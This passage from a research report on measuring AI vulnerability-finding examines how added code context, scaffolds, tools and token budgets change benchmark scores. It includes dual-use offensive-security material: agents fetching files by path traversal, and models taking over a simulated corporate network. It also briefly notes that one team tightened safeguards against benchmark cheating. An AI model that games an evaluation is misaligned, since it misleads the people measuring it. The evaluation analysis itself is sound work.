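| Solidity, with context | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| Java, function only | 28% | 84% | 84% |
| Java, with context | 28% | 84% | 83% |
| C/C++, function only | 30% | 89% | 86% |
| C/C++, with context | 35% | 90% | 88% |

Context barely helped the models tell vulnerable code from safe code. It helped most clearly with naming the type of flaw in C/C++ code, and much of that gain came from QwQ-32B, which named the right type in 99 of 150 vulnerable cases with context, up from 72 without it. But QwQ-32B flagged 141 of the vulnerable cases with or without context, and context slightly increased the number of safe cases it flagged, from 123 to 129.

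The way Sun and colleagues chose the context could explain this pattern. For vulnerable cases, they supplied the functions that the code calls and also functions named in the case's own vulnerability report. A report on the invented shop would name `download`, so the model would receive that function without searching for it. The selection can also hint at the type of flaw. If the extra code for a memory function includes the function that releases the memory, a model may guess that the program uses the memory after releasing it.

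The named functions may also have helped legitimately, by containing evidence the model needed. To find out, an evaluator could treat vulnerable and safe cases alike, either by rerunning the vulnerable cases with only the called functions or by supplying the direct callers and callees for every case.

Context affected individual models inconsistently. With the plain prompt and no retrieved knowledge, it lowered QwQ-32B's F1 on Solidity from 45 to 39 and raised it on C/C++ from 35 to 47. For o4-mini, it raised F1 on Java from 23 to 31 and lowered it on C/C++ from 28 to 20. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning models tend to do best without context, citing QwQ-32B's top C/C++ score as an example. But their detailed results give that score as 47.8 with context and 43.3 without.

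### Context built around the known flaw

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* attributes the poor results in earlier tests to missing context. Its framework, CORRECT, has 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from 364 projects. The main experiments tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs. The functions averaged 1,574 tokens, and the added context averaged 13,249.

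To build the context, the researchers collected the functions that the target code calls, up to two levels deep, along with type declarations and global variables. They kept only the statements relevant to the known flaw, marked the relevant ones with the comment "//potential", and told the model to analyze only those. Someone scanning unfamiliar code couldn't produce this context, because they wouldn't know which statements to keep or mark.

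The rules also leave out callers. For `read_invoice`, the rules would probably mark `filename` as worth examining but not supply `download`, so the model would get a hint without the evidence needed to confirm it.

With the functions alone, most models judged 50% to 55% of cases correctly, about the same as guessing. With more context and CORRECT's stricter scoring mode, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% and judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs. However, this comparison changes the scoring as well as the context. The model must now explain the real flaw in vulnerable code. If it raises a false alarm about something else in patched code, the evaluator doesn't immediately count an error, but tells the model to ignore that finding and look again, for up to four rounds. A more lenient mode counts such a false alarm as a correct answer.

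The scoring change could produce a gain by itself. Suppose a model flags both versions of all 100 pairs. It names the true flaw in 40 of the vulnerable versions and wrongly repeats it in 10 of the patched ones. Ordinary scoring marks 100 of its 200 verdicts correct, or 50%. The lenient mode marks 130 correct (40 plus 90), or 65%, for the same answers. The lenient mode may well be fairer, but the extra 15 points don't come from context. The experiment included an arm with context and ordinary scoring, which would separate the two effects, but the CORRECT paper bases its main conclusion on the combined change.

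Some errors remained even with this help. The researchers examined 21 patched functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged and DeepSeek-V3 correctly cleared. In 19 of them, DeepSeek-R1 noticed the fix but judged it insufficient. Missing context can't explain these errors if the supplied code was enough to judge the fix, so at least some were probably failures of reasoning.

### Callers and callees, pasted in or fetched

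JitVul, the benchmark in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, chooses context without using the known flaw. It covers 879 CVEs in C and C++ projects, each with a vulnerable and a patched version. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, judged the functions in three ways:

- Function alone.
- Pasted context: the function plus the five callers and callees whose wording was most similar to its own.
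- Agent: the function plus tools that list callers, list callees and fetch a function's code on request.

These are GPT-4o's results, with the share of pairs in which it judged both versions correctly:

| Method | F1, plain prompt | Pairs correct, plain prompt | F1, step-by-step prompt | Pairs correct, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 66.0 | 1.0% | 62.2 | 15.0% |
| Pasted context | 63.3 | 1.0% | 62.6 | 18.7% |
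| Agent | 57.8 | 17.6% | 58.1 | 19.1% |

With the plain prompt, the agent had a lower F1 than the other two methods but got far more pairs right, because they flagged nearly everything. But with a step-by-step prompt, the function-only method got 15% of pairs right, and the agent beat pasted context by only half a point. The agent's instructions already make it alternate between reasoning and using tools, so much of its advantage under the plain prompt may have come from the reasoning rather than the extra code.

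GPT-4o-mini's results are stronger evidence that fetching code helps. With the step-by-step prompt, it got 3.4% of pairs right when given the function alone, 4.9% with pasted context and 16.8% as an agent that could fetch code. But neither model exceeded 20.2% in any setup, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Pasted context had no consistent effect. Across both models and four prompts, it raised the share of correct pairs in four comparisons, one of them by only a hundredth of a point, and lowered it in the other four. The JitVul paper suggests that choosing code by similar wording brings in noise. For example, the `download` function shares few words with `read_invoice`, so a search based on wording might rank it below several harmless callers.

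JitVul agrees with LLM4Vuln that adding related functions to a prompt doesn't reliably help. Both tested models that flagged most code as vulnerable whatever they were shown, and extra evidence is of little use to such models. CORRECT reports a much larger improvement, but it marks the relevant statements and changes the scoring, so its result doesn't contradict the other two papers' findings on ordinary context.

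### A production codebase with unpublished flaws

In October 2026, Galea Curmi and Wilde published a study of context in a more realistic setting. They scanned about 150 files of the production codebase mentioned earlier, which has non-public flaws. The program, codenamed Conduit, passes requests to language model providers. They used the DeepSec scanner and changed only what the model saw when it investigated a file. The pattern search that picked the files stayed the same, as did the later step in which each model rechecked its own findings.

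The minimal prompt was a few sentences asking the model to review the source code for security vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt added a role, a severity scale, a table of about 27 flaw categories, advice on false alarms and a list of ways to bypass login checks.

Six further arms combined the engineered prompt with information extracted automatically from the project:

- CodeQL graph: a call graph, which maps the functions that call one another, with hints about where outside input enters and where it could do harm. CodeQL, a program for searching code, produced the map. The researchers chose this as their main context arm in advance.
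- Trailmark graph: the same kind of map and hints, produced by a different program.
- Graph on request: a small part of the map, with a tool for looking up the rest.
- Hints only: the possible inputs, dangerous operations and safety checks, without the map.
- Project files: documentation and configuration, with no map or hints.
- Combined: the Trailmark map, hints and project files together.

For the invented shop, a graph arm would show the model that a web address leads to `download`, which calls `read_invoice`, which opens a file. Unlike CORRECT, this extraction doesn't depend on knowing which files contain real flaws.

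The researchers tested four models, from the small Gemma-4-31B to GPT-5.5, which they chose to represent the frontier. Each model ran twice in each arm. The scores below are average numbers of confirmed security flaws:

| Arm | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-5.1 | Composer-2.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 13.0 | 30.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| Engineered prompt | 21.0 | 71.5 | 91.5 | 86.5 |
| With CodeQL graph | 25.5 | 42.0 | 87.0 | 80.0 |
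| With Trailmark graph | 23.0 | 40.5 | 73.5 | 91.0 |
| With graph on request | 17.0 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| With hints only | 18.0 | 35.5 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| With project files | 17.5 | 31.5 | 69.0 | 84.0 |
| Combined | 22.5 | 32.0 | 77.5 | 83.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde also weighted each flaw by severity, from 5 points for critical to 2 for low. Their headline result is that replacing the minimal prompt with the engineered prompt plus the CodeQL graph raised the weighted score by 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5. This suggests that stronger models benefit less from context.

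The percentages exaggerate this trend because the weaker models started much lower. Gemma, GLM and Composer gained about the same amount, at 46.5, 42.5 and 50.5 points. Only GPT-5.5 clearly differs, with a gain of 6 points.

The comparison also changes two components at once. Adding the CodeQL graph to the engineered prompt raised the number of flaws found by 4.5 for Gemma, but lowered it by 29.5 for GLM, 4.5 for Composer and 6.5 for GPT-5.5. For those three models, the engineered prompt accounts for all or more than all of the improvement over the minimal prompt.

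The graph may not have caused GLM's large fall. The engineered-prompt runs came from a different experiment by the same researchers, and for GLM and Composer they cost roughly three to five times as much as most of the context runs. GLM's results in all six context arms are closer to its minimal-prompt result than to its engineered-prompt result. Either adding any context nearly cancelled the benefit of the engineered prompt, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way, such as how much work the model did on each file. Costs were similar for Gemma and GPT-5.5, so their comparisons are more trustworthy.

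The type of graph mattered too. GPT-5.5 found 80 flaws with the CodeQL graph and 91 with the Trailmark graph, more than with the engineered prompt alone. The two graphs gave the models substantially different information. In a sample of matching file groups, the CodeQL version listed 702 facts and the Trailmark version 280, with 214 in common. An evaluator who reports the effect of "a call graph" should therefore say which program made it and what it included.

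The arm with a graph on request varied between models for a different reason. GPT-5.5 used the lookup tool in every group of files where it was available, but Gemma used it in only 3 of 32 in each run, so Gemma's score in this arm mostly reflects the small part of the map it received at the start.

### False reports, costs and repeated runs

More findings are less useful if many are wrong. The false-report rate below is the share of findings that a model kept after its own recheck but later review rejected or couldn't resolve.

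| | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-5.1 | Composer-2.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports, minimal prompt | 32.3% | 13.3% | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| False reports, engineered prompt | 20.8% | 28.4% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| False reports, with CodeQL graph | 32.9% | 29.4% | 18.3% | 5.3% |
| Cost per run, minimal prompt | $0.12 | $13.30 | $6.40 | $99.70 |
| Cost per run, engineered prompt | $0.22 | $70.80 | $19.90 | $108.20 |
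| Cost per run, with CodeQL graph | $0.25 | $24.10 | $5.10 | $107.30 |

Gemma was the only model to find more with the CodeQL graph than with the engineered prompt alone, but its false-report rate rose from 20.8% to 32.9%. That works out to about 7 more false reports per run for 4.5 more real flaws. Whether this is an improvement depends on how long it takes to check a report. The costs cover the models' work but not this checking, and some are estimates from list prices.

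Two runs per arm are too few to measure small effects. GPT-5.5 averaged 80 flaws with both the minimal prompt and the CodeQL graph, but it found 88 and 72 in the two minimal-prompt runs and 78 and 82 in the two CodeQL runs. GLM found 29 flaws in one CodeQL run and 55 in the other. Gemma's gain is more consistent, though it comes from only four runs. Gemma found 26 and 25 flaws with CodeQL, compared with 19 and 23 with the engineered prompt.

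Repeated runs also found different flaws. With the engineered prompt, GPT-5.5 found 91 flaws in one run and 82 in the other, with 62 in common. The second run found 20 flaws that the first had missed, with the same set-up. An evaluator who ran each arm once and listed the flaws found "only with context" would probably credit the context with many that a second run without it would have found. Across the 24 combinations of model and agent software in the wider study, an average run found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same combination found in two runs combined.

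The self-check may also hide some effects of context. Each model rechecks its findings without the added graph, so it might reject a correct finding that the graph had helped it make. In an audit, 12 other models kept 3,979 findings that later review confirmed, including ordinary bugs, and discarded 455 that were also real. Nobody has measured whether models are more likely to discard a real finding if they made it with extra context.

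Galea Curmi and Wilde then tried the CodeQL graph on 21 cases from CyberGym. In each case, the researchers picked a C or C++ file and the model had to find a known flaw in it. With the graph, Composer found 19 flaws instead of 17, GPT-5.5 found 15 instead of 14, GLM found 10 instead of 8, and Gemma found 5 instead of 4. Each model gained only one or two cases, and the weaker models gained no more than the stronger ones. The flaws were public, so a model may have remembered some of them.

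The main results come from a single program, so the ranking of the arms could differ on other programs. Models assigned the severity labels, which maintainers often considered too high. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that they had no control with irrelevant text of the same length. The project-files arm partly fills this gap because it adds text without a graph, and it did worse than the engineered prompt alone for every model. But real documentation has meaningful content, so this arm can't separate the effects of length and content.

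### What choosing the function contributes

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, and described serious flaws the model had found in widely used software. Two of these flaws, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD, became test cases for other models. The FreeBSD flaw lets a network message overflow the space reserved for it. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler and depends on comparisons that give contradictory results when two numbers are very far apart.

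In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the relevant code to eight small or inexpensive models. Fort works at AISLE, a company with its own system for finding vulnerabilities, and argues that such systems matter more than the model inside them. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, but only one recovered the full explanation of the OpenBSD flaw. For FreeBSD, Fort showed the models only the vulnerable function and told them that the data's length came from the network. In the invented shop, this would be like showing a model `read_invoice` and telling it that visitors control `filename`.

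After a reader reported that one of the models also flagged the patched FreeBSD function, Fort ran six of the models three times on each version. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but also the patched version in 12 of 18. Three of the six flagged the patched version every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b never flagged it.

Many of the false alarms depended on the length being negative. A declaration in another FreeBSD file rules this out, but the models could not check that unless the prompt included the declaration. The test may therefore have made the vulnerable version too easy, by pointing at the function, and the patched version too hard, by leaving out the declaration.

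Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measures the effect of choosing the function more directly. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models a simple request to find the vulnerability, first with the whole file and then with only the vulnerable function. Each model had eight attempts. The table counts the attempts on the FreeBSD flaw in which the model's main finding was the right function and it explained how the overflow gets past the length check:

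| Model | Whole file | Function only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Giving the models the relevant function instead of the whole file raised the total from 2 of 40 to 24 of 40. With the whole file, Opus mentioned the right function in seven attempts that earned no credit, but only after reporting a different flaw. Gemini scored zero even when given the function, although it recognised the general problem every time without explaining how the overflow got past the check.

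Only one of the 40 attempts to find the OpenBSD flaw in the whole file named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the cause. When given only that function, every model except Gemini usually explained at least part of the cause. However, the scoring checked for key terms and gave full marks to a DeepSeek answer that concluded that the code was safe.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE's test gave the models hints that Mythos did not have, and that the small models in a later AISLE article rediscovered only the simpler FreeBSD flaw. These are good objections to the idea that small models can match Mythos at searching a codebase. Fort says the original experiments did not test codebase search. Semgrep's models explained the FreeBSD overflow in 24 of 40 attempts when they knew which function to examine, so the post is less accurate in saying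 that they mostly failed even with that information.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that Anthropic claimed a leap both in finding flaws and in exploiting them. Tests that ask a model to identify a flaw in a chosen function provide little evidence about exploitation. Fort did ask the small models how to fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes into the 304 bytes available. None proposed Mythos's solution of spreading the attack over 15 messages. Some proposed alternatives, but Fort didn't test whether they would work.

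Semgrep concludes that conventional software should first pick out suspicious code for a model to examine. Its experiment supports this only indirectly, because people who already knew the answer chose the function. The gain from 2 to 24 is therefore closer to the most a filter could add. A real filter might miss the function or return it among 50 others, each of which could cause a false alarm.

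Suppose a file has 100 functions, one of them vulnerable, and a scanner shows them to a model one at a time. A model that flags the vulnerable function and 5% of the safe ones will produce one correct warning and about five false ones. If it flags two-thirds of the safe functions, the rate in Fort's patched runs, it will produce about 66 false warnings. Most safe functions are probably easier to judge correctly than a patched version of a vulnerable one, so the actual number of false warnings should be lower, but neither experiment measured it.

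An evaluator could run the same model and prompt on the whole file, the vulnerable function, its patched version, and a random sample of safe functions from the same file. The results would show how much the model gains when someone chooses the function for it, and how many false alarms it would raise if nobody did.

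## Changing the tools and the agent software around the model

The filter that Semgrep recommends would be part of a scaffold and would do security work before the model read any code. Other parts of a scaffold only help the model use abilities it already has. Swapping scaffolds usually changes both kinds of parts, so a different score doesn't by itself show how much of the security work the model did.

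### What a scaffold does during an attempt

Most agents run in a loop. For the invented shop, an attempt might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and any standing instructions.
2. The model replies with a request, such as a search for the callers of `read_invoice`.
3. The scaffold runs the search, shortens the output if necessary and adds it to the history.
4. The model reads the history and makes its next request, perhaps to fetch `../passwords.txt` from the running shop.
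5. If the history grows too long, the scaffold drops or summarises the older parts.
6. The scaffold ends the attempt when the model submits an answer or gives up, or when the time, money or tokens run out.

Some tools, such as the pattern search for `open` calls described earlier, can find flaws with no help from the model. A fuzzer runs a program on many varied inputs, and it will trigger the shop's flaw if someone has put `../passwords.txt` among its starting inputs. When a C program misuses memory, a crash detector such as AddressSanitizer stops it and reports the type of error.

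Other parts of a scaffold correct the model's working habits. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes software that rewrites the scaffolds of agents used to repair security flaws. One rewritten scaffold interrupts an agent after three repeated commands, and another doesn't let the agent finish until it has tested its patch. A single edit that made the model write its current hypothesis before each command raised one measure of success by 32.5 percentage points. None of these changes gave the models new knowledge about vulnerabilities.

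Evaluators can reasonably count gains like these as the model's ability, since the model still has to find the cause and write the repair. If a pattern search finds the flaw, that result reflects the scaffold's ability instead. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can run the same scaffold with a very weak model, or with no model if the software allows it. If the score hardly changes, most of it came from the scaffold.

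Models can also write tools during an attempt. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that a fuzzer needs small programs to connect it to the code under test, and that writing them used to be difficult manual work but agents can now do it. A connecting program is part of the model's contribution if the model writes it, and part of the scaffold if it is supplied in advance.

### A small model in a pipeline that found nine flaws

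In the planted-flaw test by Riegler and colleagues, the pipeline relied mostly on tools that don't need a model. It used LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and ran in about four minutes on a laptop. Seven copies of the model with different roles examined the source code with the help of pattern searches, and a table converted the matched patterns into CWE numbers. The pipeline then fuzzed the program under AddressSanitizer, using inputs the researchers had prepared and variations the model generated.

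For comparison, the team removed the prepared inputs, pattern searches and conversion table, so the model had to write its own inputs and identify the flawed lines itself.

| Configuration | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 9 of 9 |
| Hand-built parts off, counting flawed lines the model cited | 2 of 9 |
| Hand-built parts off, counting crashes the model's inputs caused | 0 of 9 |

The model named the right type for only one of the two flaws it cited. Its inputs included unfinished commands and placeholder text. The breakdown of the full pipeline's results shows how little it needed the model:

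| What found the flaw | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing only | Heap overflow, format string, use-after-free, double free, null pointer |
| Pattern search and fuzzing | Stack overflow, command injection |
| A search for risky arithmetic | Integer overflow |
| A role-specific search, and the model | Hard-coded password |

The 9 and the 0 come from different tests, which exaggerates the gap. The model couldn't have scored 9 by causing crashes, because a hard-coded password doesn't crash a program. The full pipeline found seven flaws by fuzzing and four by examining the source code. The model found none when it wrote the fuzzing inputs and two when it examined the code alone, or one if it also had to identify the type of flaw correctly. The hand-built parts therefore mattered far more for triggering flaws than for spotting suspicious lines.

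Even these smaller gaps may not hold elsewhere. Riegler and colleagues had tuned the pipeline on the nine flaws in their one small test program. For example, it found the integer overflow only after they added a search for that kind of arithmetic. Each flaw that tuning added to the pipeline's total widened the gap, though they argue that tuning didn't create it, because no amount of tuning would make the unaided model find the flaws. On an unfamiliar program, the same hand-built parts might find far fewer flaws.

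The experiment also used only one size of model, so it can't show whether a larger one would need the pipeline. The unaided result is uncertain too, because the number of flaws the model identified by citing code varied from 0 to 4 across runs of the same configuration. Running the pipeline with no model would have been useful, and the breakdown suggests that it would find nearly all nine flaws.

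One part of SWE-Test, the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, includes something close to a no-model baseline. It gives each agent the inputs that a fuzzer has collected over 72 hours and scores only what the agent adds. The measure is coverage, the share of the code that the inputs cause to run:

score = (final coverage − fuzzer's coverage) / (100 − fuzzer's coverage)

If the fuzzer reached 60% of the lines and the agent raised this to 70%, the score for lines would be 0.25. Five models, each given 12 hours per program, also found 13 distinct bugs that the researchers confirmed. An evaluator could run the fuzzer alone for another 12 hours to check whether it would have made the same progress.

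### Feedback from running the program

The main SWE-Test experiment measures the effect of one tool on the benchmark's 60 tasks, in which the agent has to make a real C or C++ program take a particular branch. In one arm, the agent can submit trial inputs to a verifier, which reports roughly how close they came to the target. In the other arm, it has no verifier. These are the success rates of seven models in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software:

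| Model | Without feedback | With feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 15.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% | 26.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 26.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 21.7 |
| Mean | 19.3% | 36.4% | 17.1 |

Feedback helped every model, and the models that had done badly without it generally gained the most. Without feedback, Kimi-K3 solved three times as many tasks as Kimi-K2.6, but with feedback the two tied. An evaluator who ran only the tests with feedback would miss a large difference in how well the two models worked out inputs from the code. Each model had one attempt per task, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

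Shi and colleagues also recorded how far each attempt got. Without feedback, agents reached the right function in 62.6% of attempts, and 30.8% of those went on to take the target branch. With feedback, the figures were 75.2% and 48.4%. Multiplying each pair gives the average success rates of 19.3% and 36.4%. Improving only the first figure would have raised the success rate to about 23%, compared with about 30% for improving only the second. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting the details of the input right once the agent had reached the function.

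The verifier is a hint as well as a tool, because it is built with knowledge of the target. Nobody searching real software can be told how close an input is to an undiscovered flaw. The feedback scores are therefore a better measure of how well agents use feedback than of how many flaws they would find in practice.

The value of feedback also depended on the scaffold. Shi and colleagues ran five of the models in Terminus 2, a scaffold that isn't tied to any model vendor:

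| Mean of the same five models | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 12% | 33% |
| Terminus 2 | 3% | 7% |

Feedback added 21 points in Claude Code but only 4 in Terminus 2. Using the tools more didn't necessarily help. Kimi-K2.6 succeeded less often in Terminus 2 than in Kimi Code, its vendor's scaffold, even though it made a median of about 243 tool calls per attempt in Terminus 2 and 68 in Kimi Code.

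Scores this close to zero could also mean that something was broken. Terminus 2 works well on other command-line tasks, with several models scoring above 80% on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard*. But scaffolds do contain bugs, and *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) used automatically generated tests to find 122 in agent software, 88 of them previously unreported. Reading some of the failed attempts would help rule out a bug here.

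### Taking a tool away

An evaluator can also remove one tool and keep the rest of the scaffold. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment by government testers from several countries. The testers gave two unnamed open models, E and F, 119 capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench and InterCode benchmarks. The agents normally had one tool for running commands in bash, the standard Linux command line, and another for running Python programs. The testers removed one tool at a time.

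Success rates fell slightly when the testers removed a tool, most clearly when Model E lost the bash tool. But removing a tool had no significant effect in their statistical model, which combined all their experiments.

Bash and Python were both still installed on the test machine, so this doesn't mean that the models could manage without them. Agents without the Python tool started Python from bash, and agents without the bash tool ran bash commands from inside a Python program. The experiment mainly measured how well agents coped without a direct way to run one of the two. The instructions still listed the removed tool, so some agents also wasted steps trying to use it.

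The workarounds used many more tokens. Across ten attempts at each of the 79 InterCode tasks, removing the Python tool increased token use by 604 million for Model E and 372 million for Model F, or about 760,000 and 470,000 per attempt. Seah and colleagues describe the increases as 13-fold and 120-fold, but the second figure looks wrong. It implies that Model F's 790 attempts with the tool used about 3 million tokens in total, yet some of those attempts each reached the limit of 2.5 million.

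The same experiment might have shown a large drop in success with a much smaller token limit. The testers would have to uninstall Python to find out what Python itself contributes, as they suggest for future work. CTFAgent lost 12 of its 73 solved tasks without its improved tools, perhaps because an agent can't easily replace a good decompiler.

### One model in several scaffolds

Running the same model in several complete scaffolds shows how much the scaffolds differ overall, whereas removing a tool shows the effect of only one part. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, which presents AgentFlow, a system that automatically designs teams of agents, reports that changing only the scaffold can change success rates several-fold. Riegler and colleagues summarise this result as success rates of 20% to 80% for a fixed model across publicly ranked scaffolds.

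This fourfold range comes from 89 general command-line tasks, not vulnerability discovery. Other lists for the same benchmark, TerminalBench 2, show a narrower range. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* gives AgentFlow 84.3% and Terminus 2 65.6%. *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives Claude Code 58.0%. The highest of these scores is about one and a half times the lowest. The fourfold range probably includes weaker scaffolds that these lists leave out, so it is a poor estimate of the difference between two good scaffolds.

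AgentFlow also found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, all confirmed by the vendor. It ran an open model for seven days on a cluster of 192 GPUs. This shows that the system can find real flaws, but without a run of the same model in a plain scaffold on the same budget, we can't tell how much AgentFlow's design contributed.

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) compared five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks, using the same model, alias2-mini, and allowing each scaffold one attempt per task. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model, two of the scaffolds, and CSI, a system that runs several scaffolds together.

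| Scaffold | Maker | Tasks solved | Tokens read per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 15 | 31 million |
| Codex | OpenAI | 15 | 10 million |
| GCAI | Alias Robotics | 10 | 9 million |
| Vibe | Mistral | 10 | 6 million |
| CAI | Alias Robotics | 7 | 5 million |

Claude Code solved nine tasks that CAI missed, and CAI solved one that Claude Code missed. Chance would rarely produce such a split. But the scaffolds had the same time limits and different budgets. CAI stopped at $10 or 100 turns, and on average it read about a sixth as many tokens as Claude Code. The table doesn't show how CAI would have done with a budget as large as Claude Code's.

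Swapping scaffolds also changed the prompt and the supplied knowledge, along with the tools. On one task, Claude Code's first message contained about 1,600 tokens, while GCAI's contained about 38,000, including advice on security methods.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that a combination of scaffolds works best. Their four main scaffolds solved 17 different tasks between them, and the CSI system, which ran all four side by side and let them share notes, solved 19. This conclusion favours Alias Robotics' own product, and the evidence for it is weak because four attempts usually solve more tasks than one, even with the same scaffold. In an earlier test by the company, alias2-mini solved 16 of the 33 tasks when it had three attempts at each, almost as many as the four scaffolds' combined 17.

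The evidence that sharing notes helped is no better. The paper lists five tasks that the system solved with shared notes but not without them, yet CAI solved three of the five without ever reading or writing notes. The paper is also inconsistent in places. One appendix table lists 17 to 20 solved tasks for each of the four main scaffolds, perhaps from runs before the team tightened its safeguards against cheating.

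A fairer test would compare four different scaffolds with four attempts by the best single scaffold, with the same total number of tokens for each side. Repeating the comparison several times would show whether a difference of two tasks is larger than chance variation.

### A common scaffold or each vendor's own

To compare models, an evaluator can put them all in one simple scaffold or run each one in its vendor's software. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) argue for a simple scaffold. Cochise is a 630-line scaffold for testing network attacks. One part keeps the overall plan and chooses the next task, and another carries out that task with ordinary commands and reports back. Researchers can read the whole program, change the model without changing anything else, and see from the logs how many tokens the model used for planning or recovering from errors.

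Happe and Cito tested Cochise on a simulated corporate network with three domains, which are groups of computers under shared administration. Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each took over all three domains in three of five runs. Opus took over accounts more than twice as fast but cost about 12 times as much per hour.

A scaffold can also be too simple. In pilot runs on the same network, the even more minimal mini-SWE-agent could break in but didn't progress to a multi-stage attack. Happe and Cito think it lacks a way to manage long attempts. If so, its failure is weak evidence of what the model could do with a written plan. They tried only one model in it, so the result may not apply to other models.

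Vendors' own scaffolds might suit their models better, because a company can adapt the two to each other. The evidence is mixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 in Kimi Code, according to the blog AI Realist, and 80.9% in Terminus 2, according to Vals AI. These were separate runs, and other settings may have differed. But Opus 4.6 did worse in Claude Code than in several scaffolds from other companies. In SWE-Test, two Chinese models did best in Anthropic's scaffold:

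| Model, with feedback | Claude Code | Its vendor's scaffold | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |

*When Agents Fail* (2026) tested many pairings of models and scaffolds on general tasks and found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. It also measures how close each scaffold brings each model to that model's best observed score. An evaluator could use this measure to choose a common scaffold under which no model scores far below its best.

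If the budget allows, it is better to test each model in both its vendor's scaffold and a shared one. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor Index* did this when selecting difficult tasks, running three models in their vendors' scaffolds and in Terminus 2. If a model leads in both, the choice of scaffold probably doesn't explain its lead. If it leads only in its vendor's scaffold, a buyer should treat the result as a score for the model and scaffold together.

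### Whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models

A capable model may plan, check its work and recover from errors without help. Happe and Cito expect the scaffolding needed for a given task to shrink as models improve. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of scaffold in an earlier benchmark, Harness-Bench. The small effect of the engineered prompt and call graph on GPT-5.5 is consistent with this.

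In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested the claim on general tasks such as searching the web and reading files. He ran five models in three scaffolds: a plain loop, a planner followed by an executor, and a team with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold for three Anthropic models, ordered from least to most capable. The table excludes attempts affected by an error in the provider's software.

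| Tasks | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easier) | 25 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Level 2 (harder) | 26 points | 22 points | 28 points |

On the easier tasks, the gap shrank as the models improved, but on the harder ones the strongest model had the largest gap. One explanation is that Opus could solve most of the easy tasks in any scaffold and needed more support on the hard ones. But the exact pattern depends on how the analysis treats the affected attempts. If they count as failures, the Level 2 gaps are 20, 10 and 14 points.

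The plain loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool. Opus gained almost equally from the two more structured scaffolds, which shared a set of tools. Much of its 28-point gap may therefore come from the tools rather than how the scaffold organised the work.

SWE-Test gives a similar warning for cyber tasks. With feedback, moving from Terminus 2 to Claude Code raised GLM-5.1's score from 1.7% to 23.3% and that of its stronger successor, GLM-5.2, from 10.0% to 41.7%. The stronger model gained more in percentage points (32, compared with 22) but less as a multiple (4 times, compared with 14), so which model benefited more depends on the measure used.

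The claim is most plausible for tasks well within a model's ability, where a scaffold can add little. Evaluators usually care most about tasks at the edge of what a model can do, where the choice of scaffold may still matter.

### Giving every arm the same token budget

Larger token budgets raise scores on many cyber tasks, so a scaffold can look better simply because it uses more tokens. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a comparison in which scaffolds differed by a factor of up to 40 in tokens per solved task but only slightly in success rate.

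The differences are large partly because the agent loop resends the history to the model at every step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads 500,000 tokens at step 100 and about 25 million over all 100 steps. A scaffold that shortens tool outputs or encourages brief replies can take many more steps on the same budget. On one task in the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Claude Code read 18.2 million tokens over 219 turns.

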